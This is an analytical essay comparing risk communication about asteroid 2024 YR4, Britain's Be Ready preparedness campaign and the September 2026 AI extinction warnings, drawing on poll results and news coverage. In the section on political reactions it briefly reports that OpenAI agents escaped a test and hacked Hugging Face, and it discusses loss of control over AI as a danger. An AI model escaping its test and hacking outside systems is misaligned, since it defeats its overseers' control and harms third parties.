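Astronomers rate asteroid threats from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the chance of impact with the damage it would do. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the scale, and astronomers adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999. The first version put levels 2 to 4 under the heading "Events Meriting Concern". This heading poorly described asteroids that astronomers fully expected to rule out, and some of the resulting news stories were frightening. In 2005 Binzel and his colleagues changed it to "Meriting Attention by Astronomers". They also renamed level 1 "Normal" and added that new observations would probably return the object to level 0.

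| Level | What it means | What the wording asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | Nothing |
| 1 | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely | No public attention or concern |
| 2 | A fairly close pass, with a collision very unlikely | Attention from astronomers only |
| 3–4 | At least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction | Attention from the public and officials, if it is less than ten years away |
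| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global disaster | Contingency planning by governments, if it is near enough in time |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, from local to global in its effects | Nothing: the text describes the damage |

2024 YR4 spent about three and a half weeks at level 3 on the Torino scale. Only Apophis, a much larger asteroid, has been rated higher, at level 4 for a few days in 2004.

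The scale includes no instructions for households at any level, and at most calls for the public's attention. That was right for 2024 YR4, because families had no sensible action to take until astronomers knew whether and where the asteroid would hit.

After the all-clear, Binzel's comment to Space.com became a headline, *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*. The chance was actually 1 in 20,000, but calling it zero was fair. An asteroid of this size hits the Earth every few thousand years on average, so the chance of an undiscovered one hitting by the end of 2032 is a few in a thousand, and 1 in 20,000 is negligible by comparison.

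### Who had to do what

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), coordinated by NASA, watches for asteroids and sends notices to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passes them to governments. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies to consider sending a spacecraft. Its guidelines suggest that it start planning when an asteroid over 50 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. IAWN had also agreed on a 10% threshold for planning on the ground, including for evacuation.

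2024 YR4 met SMPAG's guidelines, but on 5 February the group decided it was too early to recommend a mission. Better data would arrive by May at the latest, and waiting would do little harm.

There was some reason to think a deflection mission could work. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one, and shortened Dimorphos's twelve-hour orbit by about half an hour. BBC Sky at Night Magazine reminded readers of this while the odds for 2024 YR4 were still uncertain. A small push can be enough if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 1,300 km over four years from the speed change alone, and the total is usually larger because the push also changes how long each orbit takes.

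Despite the successful test, no spacecraft was ready to launch. Engineers who later studied the options for 2024 YR4 found that a mission could in theory have left in December 2025 and reached the asteroid in early 2027, but Brent Barbee, the NASA engineer who led the work, said nobody could currently prepare one that fast.

Evacuation was the more dependable remedy. IAWN expected blast damage to reach at most 50 km from the impact, and astronomers would have known the date years ahead and eventually the place. A family with a car could then have escaped, as it can from a hurricane.

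### What the agencies published and what they held back

The raw observations and the impact odds were on public websites throughout, so the agencies could not realistically have kept the asteroid quiet. In January, NASA's planetary defence staff told their managers that it might therefore attract attention before the official notice. ESA advised its partners to give the known facts, avoid speculation and mention that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss.

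NASA was more reserved. It made few statements at first, to avoid dramatising something that would probably go away, and it asked other organisations to keep their messages in line with its own. It also thought it premature to put maps of the possible impact zone online, because a map of the Earth leaves out the much larger region of space where the asteroid would pass harmlessly. An amateur scientist published a fairly accurate one anyway, but a newspaper redrew the zone to cross several countries it had not included, and smaller papers copied the error.

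An official map with the arithmetic beside it might have done better. The possible path was roughly 20,000 km long, and an impact at any point would have done damage for at most 50 km on either side. If the asteroid hit and every point was equally likely, someone living on the path had about a 1-in-200 chance of being in the damaged area. Multiplied by the peak impact probability of 3.1%, that comes to about 1 in 6,500. People in Norway faced no danger. "A 3% chance of hitting the Earth" was correct, but neither group could learn from it what they most wanted to know, which was their own risk.

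Borzych judged the episode "generally a public relations success", but the evidence is mostly about the coverage. More than 100 news reports drew on NASA staff or information from NASA, and most were sober. A small fraction were sensational, and one video asked whether the asteroid was "going to kill us all". NASA's posts on X each had hundreds of thousands of views. None of this measures how many people were frightened, whether they understood the odds, or whether their trust in the agencies changed. A review that NASA commissioned of its own work is also likely to be favorable. The case is good evidence that institutions can publish an alarming number without obvious trouble, but poor evidence of how it affected readers.

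### What made candour easy

The agencies had an agreed way of measuring the danger. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, count 504 observations from 63 stations, and the three centres applied the same laws of motion to them. On the day the estimated risk peaked, the centres put the probability of impact at between 2.3% and 3.1%. Experts on AI disagree far more about the chance of extinction, and no observation can soon settle their disagreement.

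A named body was also in charge, and it had agreed on its warning threshold before anyone knew which asteroid would cross it. Officials therefore did not have to decide day by day whether the public could bear the news. The procedure worked even though wildfires had shut NASA's laboratory in California that month and a new American administration had taken office a week before the threshold was crossed. No similar plan covered the Moon, where an impact could have thrown up debris that damaged satellites. NASA published the odds of a lunar impact even though neither IAWN nor its own planetary defence office had instructions to watch for one.

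People had good reason to believe that institutions could deal with the asteroid, because a remedy had been partly tested and there were almost eight years in which to use it. It was accurate to say that experts were working on the problem, and it would have made very little difference if the public relaxed.

It also helped that nobody had caused the threat. NASA could announce the odds of an impact without admitting fault, and no industry stood to lose from the announcement.

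Few other dangers have all of these advantages. Climate scientists have some time and good measurements, but no single body can act on them. In early 2020 health agencies were clearly in charge of warning people about COVID-19, but they had no vaccine and only weeks to act.

Even for an asteroid, 2024 YR4 was a fairly easy test, because the answer came within a month. If its path had been closer to the Earth, it could have faded from view while the odds of impact were still 10 or 20%. The agencies would then have had to keep telling people from Colombia to India that a city might be destroyed in 2032, and that nobody could say more until 2028.

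## Household emergency kits and disruption caused by AI

Families could do nothing about asteroid 2024 YR4 in early 2025, and nobody asked them to act. They can, however, prepare for a few days without power, running water or open shops, and European governments have increasingly urged them to do so. Sweden sent a brochure called *If Crisis or War Comes* to every household in 2018, and the 2024 edition advised people to be able to manage for a week. In March 2025 the European Commission published a preparedness strategy that called for households to keep at least 72 hours of supplies.

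Britain launched its own campaign, Be Ready, on 22 October 2026, and it is due to run for three years. The advice to prepare for three days of disruption matches that of France, Ireland and the Netherlands, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026).

### What Be Ready asks for

The *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) advises people to look in their cupboards first and then pick up an extra item or two on regular shopping trips.

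| Need | What to keep at home |
|---|---|
| Water | 3 litres of bottled water per person per day, for drinking alone |
| Food | Three days of food that needs no fridge or cooking, such as tinned fish and dried fruit |
| Light and warmth | A torch, spare batteries, blankets, sleeping bags and warm clothes |
| News | A battery or wind-up FM radio and a charged power bank |
| Money and papers | Coins and notes, bank cards, copies of documents, phone numbers and details of regular medicines |
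| Health and hygiene | First aid items, essential medicine, hand sanitiser and wet wipes |
| Babies and pets | Ready-made formula (parents may be unable to boil water for powder), nappies, pet food and water |

A family of four would need 36 litres of water, which weighs 36 kg. The daily ration is more than two and a half times the two pints in the Home Office's 1980 booklet on nuclear attack.

Some of the steps the Cabinet Office recommends cost nothing. People who may need extra help can join the Priority Services Register, which gas, water and electricity companies use to identify them in an emergency, and neighbours can swap contact details. Much of the advice had been online since May 2024 on a website called *Prepare*, whose home page warned of flooding, fires and power cuts.

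Three days' supplies are meant to give emergency services time to reach the people who most need help. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) questioned 10,791 adults between February and May. A quarter thought their household could last a day at most if a power cut also affected their gas and water. In a town of 10,000 households, about 2,500 would then need help by the second day. If half of those had three days' supplies, about 1,250 would need help that soon, and crews could reach the frailest people faster.

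### Storms or hostile states

The official announcement cited the previous winter's storms and the summer's wildfires as reasons for the campaign, but did not mention hostile states. Before the launch, UK Defence Journal had reported that a minister, Louise Sandher-Jones, said the campaign would also tell people more about the threats from such states.

On launch day the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, talked about "hostile state actors or terrorists" disrupting supply chains and asked how people would cope if a supermarket's payment systems failed. AFP (2026) reported that he told the BBC the government wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed". The next day the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave storms as his example.

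This seems to have been an accident. *Supermarkets blindsided by 'shambolic' stockpiling warning* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that officials had told retailers to expect a "low key" launch led by the security minister, Dan Jarvis. Wes Streeting was only answering journalists' questions. One senior industry figure said, "It became a big deal because it's Wes".

A torch is useful whatever caused the power cut, so a checklist doesn't need to name a cause. But people may also want to know whether the government is dealing with the cause, and they can't judge that if they have heard only about storms. Many of them would already have known about threats from hostile states. In the spring survey, 42% thought a cyber attack on critical infrastructure was likely to affect their area within two years, and 28% thought the same of war, up from 19% a year earlier.

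"Alert but not alarmed" also describes how people should feel without indicating how large the danger is. The space agencies published the asteroid's impact probability and let readers decide how worried to be. Neither the Be Ready announcement nor the ministers' remarks in AFP's report included an estimate of how likely a three-day outage was.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October, the day before the launch, the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026).

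Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. TechTarget (December 2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. AFP mentioned the restrictions at the end of its story about Be Ready, but the government's announcement did not. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK (October 2026), in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, reported no large-scale attacks.

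PHP's developers and the people who ran the websites had to make the repairs, and much of the disruption came from their own precautions. In a household emergency kit, a written list of phone numbers might have helped someone who couldn't open a clinic's web page. The rest of the kit would have been useful only if attackers had reached the systems that run shops, banks or power stations. Something like that had happened in France earlier in the month, when a cyberattack on supermarket chains warmed the refrigerators in hundreds of stores and spoiled the food. AFP reported no link between that attack and AI.

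### Whether people followed the advice

Many people did buy the recommended items. In the ten days after the Be Ready campaign launched, sales of bottled water rose by 67%, hand sanitiser by 83%, and tinned and jarred goods by 37%, according to figures from the retail research firm Worldpanel reported in *Bottled water sales up 67 per cent after Be Ready campaign launch* (Ingham, 2026).

About 400,000 more people a day bought tinned meat, but the typical amount stayed at 500 grams. Worldpanel concluded that shoppers were stocking up gradually rather than panic buying. If each extra buyer bought only once, there were four million of them, or about one for every seven British households. Most of the extra demand in March 2020 also came from more households buying than usual.

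*Downing Street's 'Be Ready' campaign drives sales boost for non-perishables* (West, 2026) reports that official figures also showed shoppers stockpiling long-life products in October. The PHP scare and the attack on French supermarkets may have prompted some of this buying. The jump in hand sanitiser sales suggests that the checklist mattered too, because sanitiser was on it and the PHP scare would have led few people to buy it.

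Sales figures for tinned food can't show whether households will still have it a year later. Will Driscoll, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, describes in *Action stations* (2026) how he bought batteries, candles and a camping light when Russia put its nuclear forces on alert in 2022. His attention then drifted before he got the food and water.

The survey took place before Be Ready and covered earlier advice. Only 23% of people remembered seeing or hearing any in the past year. Of those who also remembered where, 56% (about one in eight of all adults) said they had acted on it, down from 63% in 2025.

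Even this may be too high, because people overestimate how prepared they are. In the survey, 37% said they had enough bottled water for three days when shown a list of supplies, but only 4% reported that much when asked how many litres they had.

Most people already held the beliefs that protection motivation theory treats as necessary for people to prepare. In the survey, 74% agreed that effective ways to prepare exist and 61% that they were capable of taking action, but only 13% thought their household was largely or totally prepared. Asked what might stop them from doing more, 29% chose lack of money, 25% not wanting to throw away expired products and 23% not knowing enough about what to do. A further 19% did not want to think about emergencies because they found it stressful, which is a form of defensive avoidance that surveys probably undercount.

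There is much less evidence about worry and trust. The survey ended five months before the launch, and the sales figures measure neither worry nor trust. The share of people who thought the UK was not at all prepared had already risen from 20% to 24% in a year, so a higher figure in 2027 would not prove that the campaign had unsettled anyone.

Driscoll thinks the British expect a lot from the state but dislike being told what to do. He recalls that people mostly rolled their eyes in August 2026 when the government sent a nationwide wildfire alert to phones. His friends elsewhere in Europe seemed less complacent about war, and he writes that people in Sweden have read their brochure and often store food. These are one writer's impressions, but they give some reason to doubt that household advice causes panic.

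### Who can afford to prepare

The poorest households are often the most exposed in an emergency and the least able to stock up for one. McRae (2026) raised this objection in *How can you buy food to prepare for a crisis* two weeks before the launch, and reported that many food banks were struggling to provide food from week to week. Annie McCormack, who chairs the charity Broke not Broken, told McRae that people on the poverty line would again "feel the brunt of something that has been beyond their control".

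The anti-nuclear group CND objected that the government was asking households to prepare while its own policies made the dangers worse. CND's *'Be Ready' won't keep us safe. We need to 'Protest and Survive'* (2026) compares the campaign to advice to shelter behind a door during a nuclear attack. CND wants the government to move money from the military to climate action and public services.

Officials addressed the point about cost in the launch announcement. "Those who can follow this advice should follow this advice," said Jarvis, because doing so would let emergency services give priority to people who need more help. Many of the steps are free, and the Cabinet Office says it designed the others to cost as little as possible. It also worked with charities that help people who use food banks or have insecure housing. The checklist suggests donating spare items to people who can't afford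 them.

Jarvis's argument is sound but limited. A family that buys its own water in a quiet week does no harm to a poorer neighbour, and may leave more help for that neighbour in a crisis. But the neighbour benefits only if the emergency services have the staff and supplies to use the time they gain. The argument also leaves open what the poorer family should do until help arrives.

CND's comparison is less fair, because three days of water is enough for a family whose supply fails for three days, while a door weighed down with sandbags was no use to someone whose house had burned down. CND also overstated what the announcement promised. It described the supplies as meant for surviving a "climate-related catastrophe", but the Cabinet Office was talking about temporary failures of services.

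CND has a stronger case on responsibility. In the survey, 82% of people said the UK government had full or large responsibility for preparing their area, while 31% said the same of themselves. Another 34% accepted moderate responsibility, so most people were willing to do something but expected the government to do more.

### Which AI dangers a kit would help with

An emergency kit protects people until the services they depend on return. Its value against a danger from AI therefore depends mainly on whether the disruption will end within days. The sorting below is a judgement based on that test.

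| Danger | What a household can do for itself | What it needs others to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers cut off power, payments or communications | Use the kit | Repair the systems |
| Criminals use AI for fraud | Protect accounts, and check who is calling | Block stolen payments and catch the criminals |
| Someone uses AI to engineer a pandemic | Stay at home with several weeks' supplies, and wear masks | Detect the outbreak and make vaccines |
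| People permanently lose control of advanced AI | Nothing that lasts | Prevent it |

The kit suits the first danger well. Cash lets people buy food when card payments fail, if the shop can still open its tills, and a battery radio can receive official instructions when the internet is down. Three days of supplies may not last through a power cut caused by a serious attack on the electricity grid, but they would delay a family's need for help.

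Two-step verification helps against fraud because a criminal who has stolen a password also needs a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Only 49% of people in the survey said they used it on at least one important account. Two-step verification fails if a caller with a cloned voice persuades the owner to read out the code, so it is safer to hang up and ring back on a known number. The Be Ready checklist covers none of this, which is reasonable for a campaign about outages, but completing it does not make a household safer from scams.

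A kit would give only partial protection in an engineered pandemic. A family with three days of food would have to go shopping on the fourth day, perhaps while infections were still rising. The checklist includes hand sanitiser but not masks, which would help more against a virus that spreads through the air.

Institutions' stores would matter more than household supplies. Driscoll notes that a government pandemic exercise in 2016 found the country's preparedness "not sufficient", that officials acted on few of its recommendations, and that only a third of the masks in England's stockpile were usable when COVID-19 arrived.

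Losing control of AI would not always be permanent. If an AI system disrupted the power supply and engineers managed to shut the system down, an emergency kit would help as it would in a storm. Early on, a household might not be able to tell whether the engineers would succeed, so the kit would be worth having even though it is no use against a lasting loss of control.

The Be Ready checklist, the launch announcement and the home page of *Prepare* don't mention AI. The government could accurately list AI-assisted cyberattacks as a possible cause of outages, but listing loss of control over AI beside storms would falsely reassure people.

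## The AI extinction warnings of September 2026

About six weeks before the British government launched Be Ready, a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and told the public that AI could kill everyone. Unlike the space agencies that warned about the asteroid 2024 YR4, he had no measured probability or agreed procedure, but one of his posts drew more than a hundred times as many views as any of NASA's posts about the asteroid.

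### The week of 8 September

Coxon, who was 27, had worked at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text before developers shape its behaviour. On 8 September he posted seven messages on X, saying that AI's own developers sincerely thought it could wipe out humanity by the end of 2030, and that both companies were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a technology blogger's account of the week. X counts views, not people, so the number of readers was smaller.

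Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He acknowledged that the company, for all its efforts, still lacked a plan for aligning a superintelligence and might not be on course to find one. He also said that current risks were low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

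People soon conflated these statements. Coxon was talking about 2030 and gave no probability, while Hubinger was talking about the decade ending in 2036. On 10 September, a member of the public started an open letter to Congress on Resistbot, a service for contacting legislators. The letter, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, attributes both the end-of-decade date and the 10% to Coxon and omits Hubinger's remark about current risks.

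On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for AI to gain new abilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed him. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed about the danger but proposed different remedies. Coxon had written that dealing with it might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had already explained this attitude by saying that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly and so think they must get there first.

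When reporters asked President Trump on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any", and said he was worried about failing to win in AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Three days later he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

### What Coxon asked people to do

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, describes a message from a friend who covers the arts for a local news outlet, asking about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini covers AI for a living and could not find an answer in Coxon's posts. Coxon appealed mainly to other researchers, urging them to stop putting their heads down and to call for different conditions. On Fox News he argued that countries had no choice but to cooperate, according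 to The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*. Other people on social media told the public to call their legislators, but Coxon's posts did not.

Coxon had given something close to a plain warning, which included a policy but gave readers nothing to do. Forlini thought the posts were more likely to create anxiety than change, because they named no project to shut down and no law to pass. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and expected the resulting fear to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that everything Coxon had revealed was already public.

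These would be serious faults in a whistleblower who accused a company of breaking its own rules. But Coxon was complaining that a whole industry was openly moving too fast, and a secret memo would have added little. Forlini's objection to the missing instruction is stronger, because Coxon could have told readers to write to a legislator in one more post.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues were making private plans, and he told the BBC that a few had looked at rural property. Neither rural property nor a bunker would be much use against the outcome he was warning about.

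### The sceptics and their critics

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities on the end of the world because they worked on AI. He argues that the AI industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions outsiders can't understand, and that reporters have few resources for questioning it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had already made the case that AI could cause human extinction, and a junior researcher who repeated it in 2026 added no evidence.

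Some of the coverage supports Ball. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called Coxon a former safety researcher, although his job had been in pretraining. Being good at training models also doesn't make someone good at predicting what societies will do with them. But Ball writes that the real counter-argument concerns framing, not "the numbers or probabilities". An argument about framing can explain why people find a story convincing, but it can't show whether Hubinger's 10% should be 1%.

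Ball also acknowledges a senior figure, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. On the BBC's *Newsnight* he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". His agreement makes it harder to dismiss the estimate as one employee's eccentricity, but it was still a personal judgement whose working no outsider could check. NASA's 3.1% for the asteroid came from telescope observations that other centres could use in their own calculations.

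Other critics suspect the warnings are a sales pitch, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt", and he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving shortly before the company went public. That is a good answer for him, but Hubinger and Amodei still worked there, and they could sincerely fear the technology while their company gained from its fearsome reputation. Sceptics also noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. This shows that he planned his publicity, as most people who resign with a message do, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

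Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told *The Guardian* that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. Three weeks of extinction headlines do not seem to have distracted the public. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey that Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Legislators may be easier to distract because they have time for only a few bills, and a bill about superintelligence could displace one about jobs.

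### What the polls asked

Several pollsters questioned Americans within a month of the warnings. The London firm Public First conducted the first poll, for Politico, online with 2,064 adults. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a survey with NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The table also includes a YouGov survey from the year before.

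| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | What to do about AI development | Most would slow it but not stop it |
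| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

The answers depend heavily on the options people get. Politico offered two views of the future, and 48% chose pausing development because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Many people who choose a pause in one poll would evidently accept a slowdown instead.

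The largest figure, Quinnipiac's 73%, measures how concerned people are, not how likely they think extinction is. A parent who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction could reasonably say she is very concerned. Taken literally, Politico's 17% would mean that about 45 million American adults consider the destruction of humanity almost certain, but some of them probably just wanted to express strong dislike of AI.

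### Trust in the people giving the warning

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. But in Politico's poll, about half thought the AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important.

These results are compatible, because a person can believe that a chief executive is honestly frightened and still not trust him to put safety ahead of his company. AI leaders may therefore be fairly credible when they warn that their technology is dangerous but much less credible when they promise to manage it safely. Amodei's proposal to set a careful pace relies partly on such a promise. The public preferred outside checks, with 86% telling Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards,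 even if this slowed development.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party would do better. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He was describing powerlessness, and his further remark that AI was "going to evolve" came close to fatalism.

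### Whether the warnings changed what people believed

SmarterArticles, a pseudonymous British blog, argues that in September "the belief rose on cue" but behaviour did not. It bases the claim about belief on a comparison of Politico's 63% with the 53% that YouGov had found eleven months earlier. The polls used different questions and scales. Belief rose by ten points if Politico's "moderate" risk corresponds to YouGov's "somewhat likely", but fell by 16 if only "significant" and "almost certain" do, because those two answers total 37%.

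Quinnipiac's polls allow a fair comparison because they included the same question before and after the warnings. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite, little changed from March. The question is about daily life, so extinction fears could have grown without affecting the answers. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by the middle of 2026, before Coxon resigned.

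The same is true of Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, which collected its answers in the spring. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. The survey undermines SmarterArticles' claim that AI does not come up when pollsters ask people what worries them. That claim relies on a March Gallup survey in which nobody could have chosen AI, because it was not among the sixteen problems Gallup read out.

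Americans were already uneasy about AI, and had grown more so over several years. The September warnings may have made some of them think about extinction for the first time, but no pollster had published answers to an identically worded question about extinction from both before and after 8 September.

### Frightened parents and therapy clients

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder read the warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's school in Washington. She stopped a block from the door where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder runs an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs, but she said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

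She had no way to find out whether Hubinger's figure was right. If it is, her alarm was not excessive. An American four-year-old's chance of dying from all other causes in the next ten years is well under half a percent, so a 10% risk would be more than twenty times as large as all the others combined. If the true figure is far lower, an unreliable number frightened her for little reason.

In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, describes fears about AI as a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry. Coleman expects the number of clients with these fears to "rise exponentially" but doesn't give a current number.

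Stories like these show that some people were badly frightened, but not how many. Neither witness is typical, since one studies AI's effects professionally and the other works where much of it is made. The polls measured how many people were worried, but not whether the worry impaired them. Finding out whether the warnings harmed anyone's mental health would take a study like the Bristol one on climate concern. That study found little evidence of harm, which is mildly reassuring, but few of its participants had read that they might have only four years to live.

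Chapman's survey also found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. They may have grown used to it, or people who were already worried may have avoided using it.

### Whether nothing happened

SmarterArticles' best-known evidence for public inaction is a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it shows how small the movement was beforehand but not how people responded to him.

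Public action after the warnings appears to have been modest. An Associated Press photographer photographed a small group holding placards outside New York City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The Resistbot letter had 1,577 signatures, or fewer than four for each district in the House of Representatives. Other petitions and private phone calls must have added to these, but nothing suggests that members of Congress received so many letters that they would be hard to miss.

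Politicians reacted much more visibly. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that within two days lawmakers were calling for new rules. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted one House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." By 12 September, three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate were backing the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

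Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) had reported the plan on 3 September, five days before Coxon's resignation. The resignation gave Sanders a better argument for the bill, but he was already planning it. The bill would pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems that humanity cannot fully control, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Judging by the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, this goes further than most Americans wanted.

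The clearest effect on a politician was in Michigan, where Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, called for a pause in AI development the day after the posts. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* quotes the video in which he told voters that they had probably never heard of Coxon "until today". It is harder to establish whether voters cared. Data centres were a prominent issue in several midterm races, but someone who voted against a data centre might have been thinking of electricity bills.

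Trump's position also shifted a little. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That month Amodei followed his essay with an outline of legislation that would let the government block risky training. There was other pressure in the same direction, including the news that summer that AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a test and hacked the website Hugging Face, and a July open letter from more than a thousand AI company employees.

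The claim that "nothing happened" is therefore wrong about the people in power but roughly right about the public, at least in the first few weeks. That is a short time compared with the roughly five years that CND's growth took in the 1980s, and the campaign had particular missiles to oppose.

SmarterArticles also treats it as a sign of disbelief that people read the warning and then asked a chatbot to draft an email. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who gives up a chatbot reduces the danger by almost nothing and still has to write the email. People who believe in climate change take flights for the same reason.

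### What 80,000 Hours proposed

On 25 November, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, published a list of seven projects for people who can't work on AI full time. The first three projects in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) are telling friends, family and colleagues candidly about one's concerns, repeatedly posting one's views on social media, and writing to, phoning and visiting elected representatives.

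Unlike Coxon, Wiblin explains how a letter might lead to a safer world. He argues that large majorities already want more careful development but don't care enough about the subject to worry politicians. If it became a top priority for voters, he says, the US government could stop the race without much difficulty. Only a few thousand people have the necessary expertise, and the machines cost tens of billions of dollars, come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known addresses. Politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about.

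Wiblin's point about the machines is persuasive, and it is a real difference from climate change, where the emissions come from billions of people. His point about China is less persuasive. If Chinese leaders refused to slow down, he would have Washington try technical briefings, then concessions or threats, and sabotage as a last resort. He gives no evidence that these measures would work, and attacking a nuclear power's laboratories would itself create a catastrophic risk.

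His evidence for the three suggestions is uneven. People do take cues from those they trust, and the reaction to Coxon may be an example. Jan Leike drew about 6 million views when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, and paddo thinks Coxon drew 28 times as many because serving colleagues such as Hubinger publicly agreed with him. But the Hugging Face hack happened in between, and Forlini thinks it made the public more willing to listen.

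The case for posting on social media is weaker. Every day Wiblin sees accounts he thinks are bots claiming that most people oppose regulation, and he thinks the deception "probably works" on journalists and officials. He doesn't know who pays for it. If officials can't tell bots from voters, another thousand sincere posts may not stand out to them, but a constituent's visit to their office is hard to fake.

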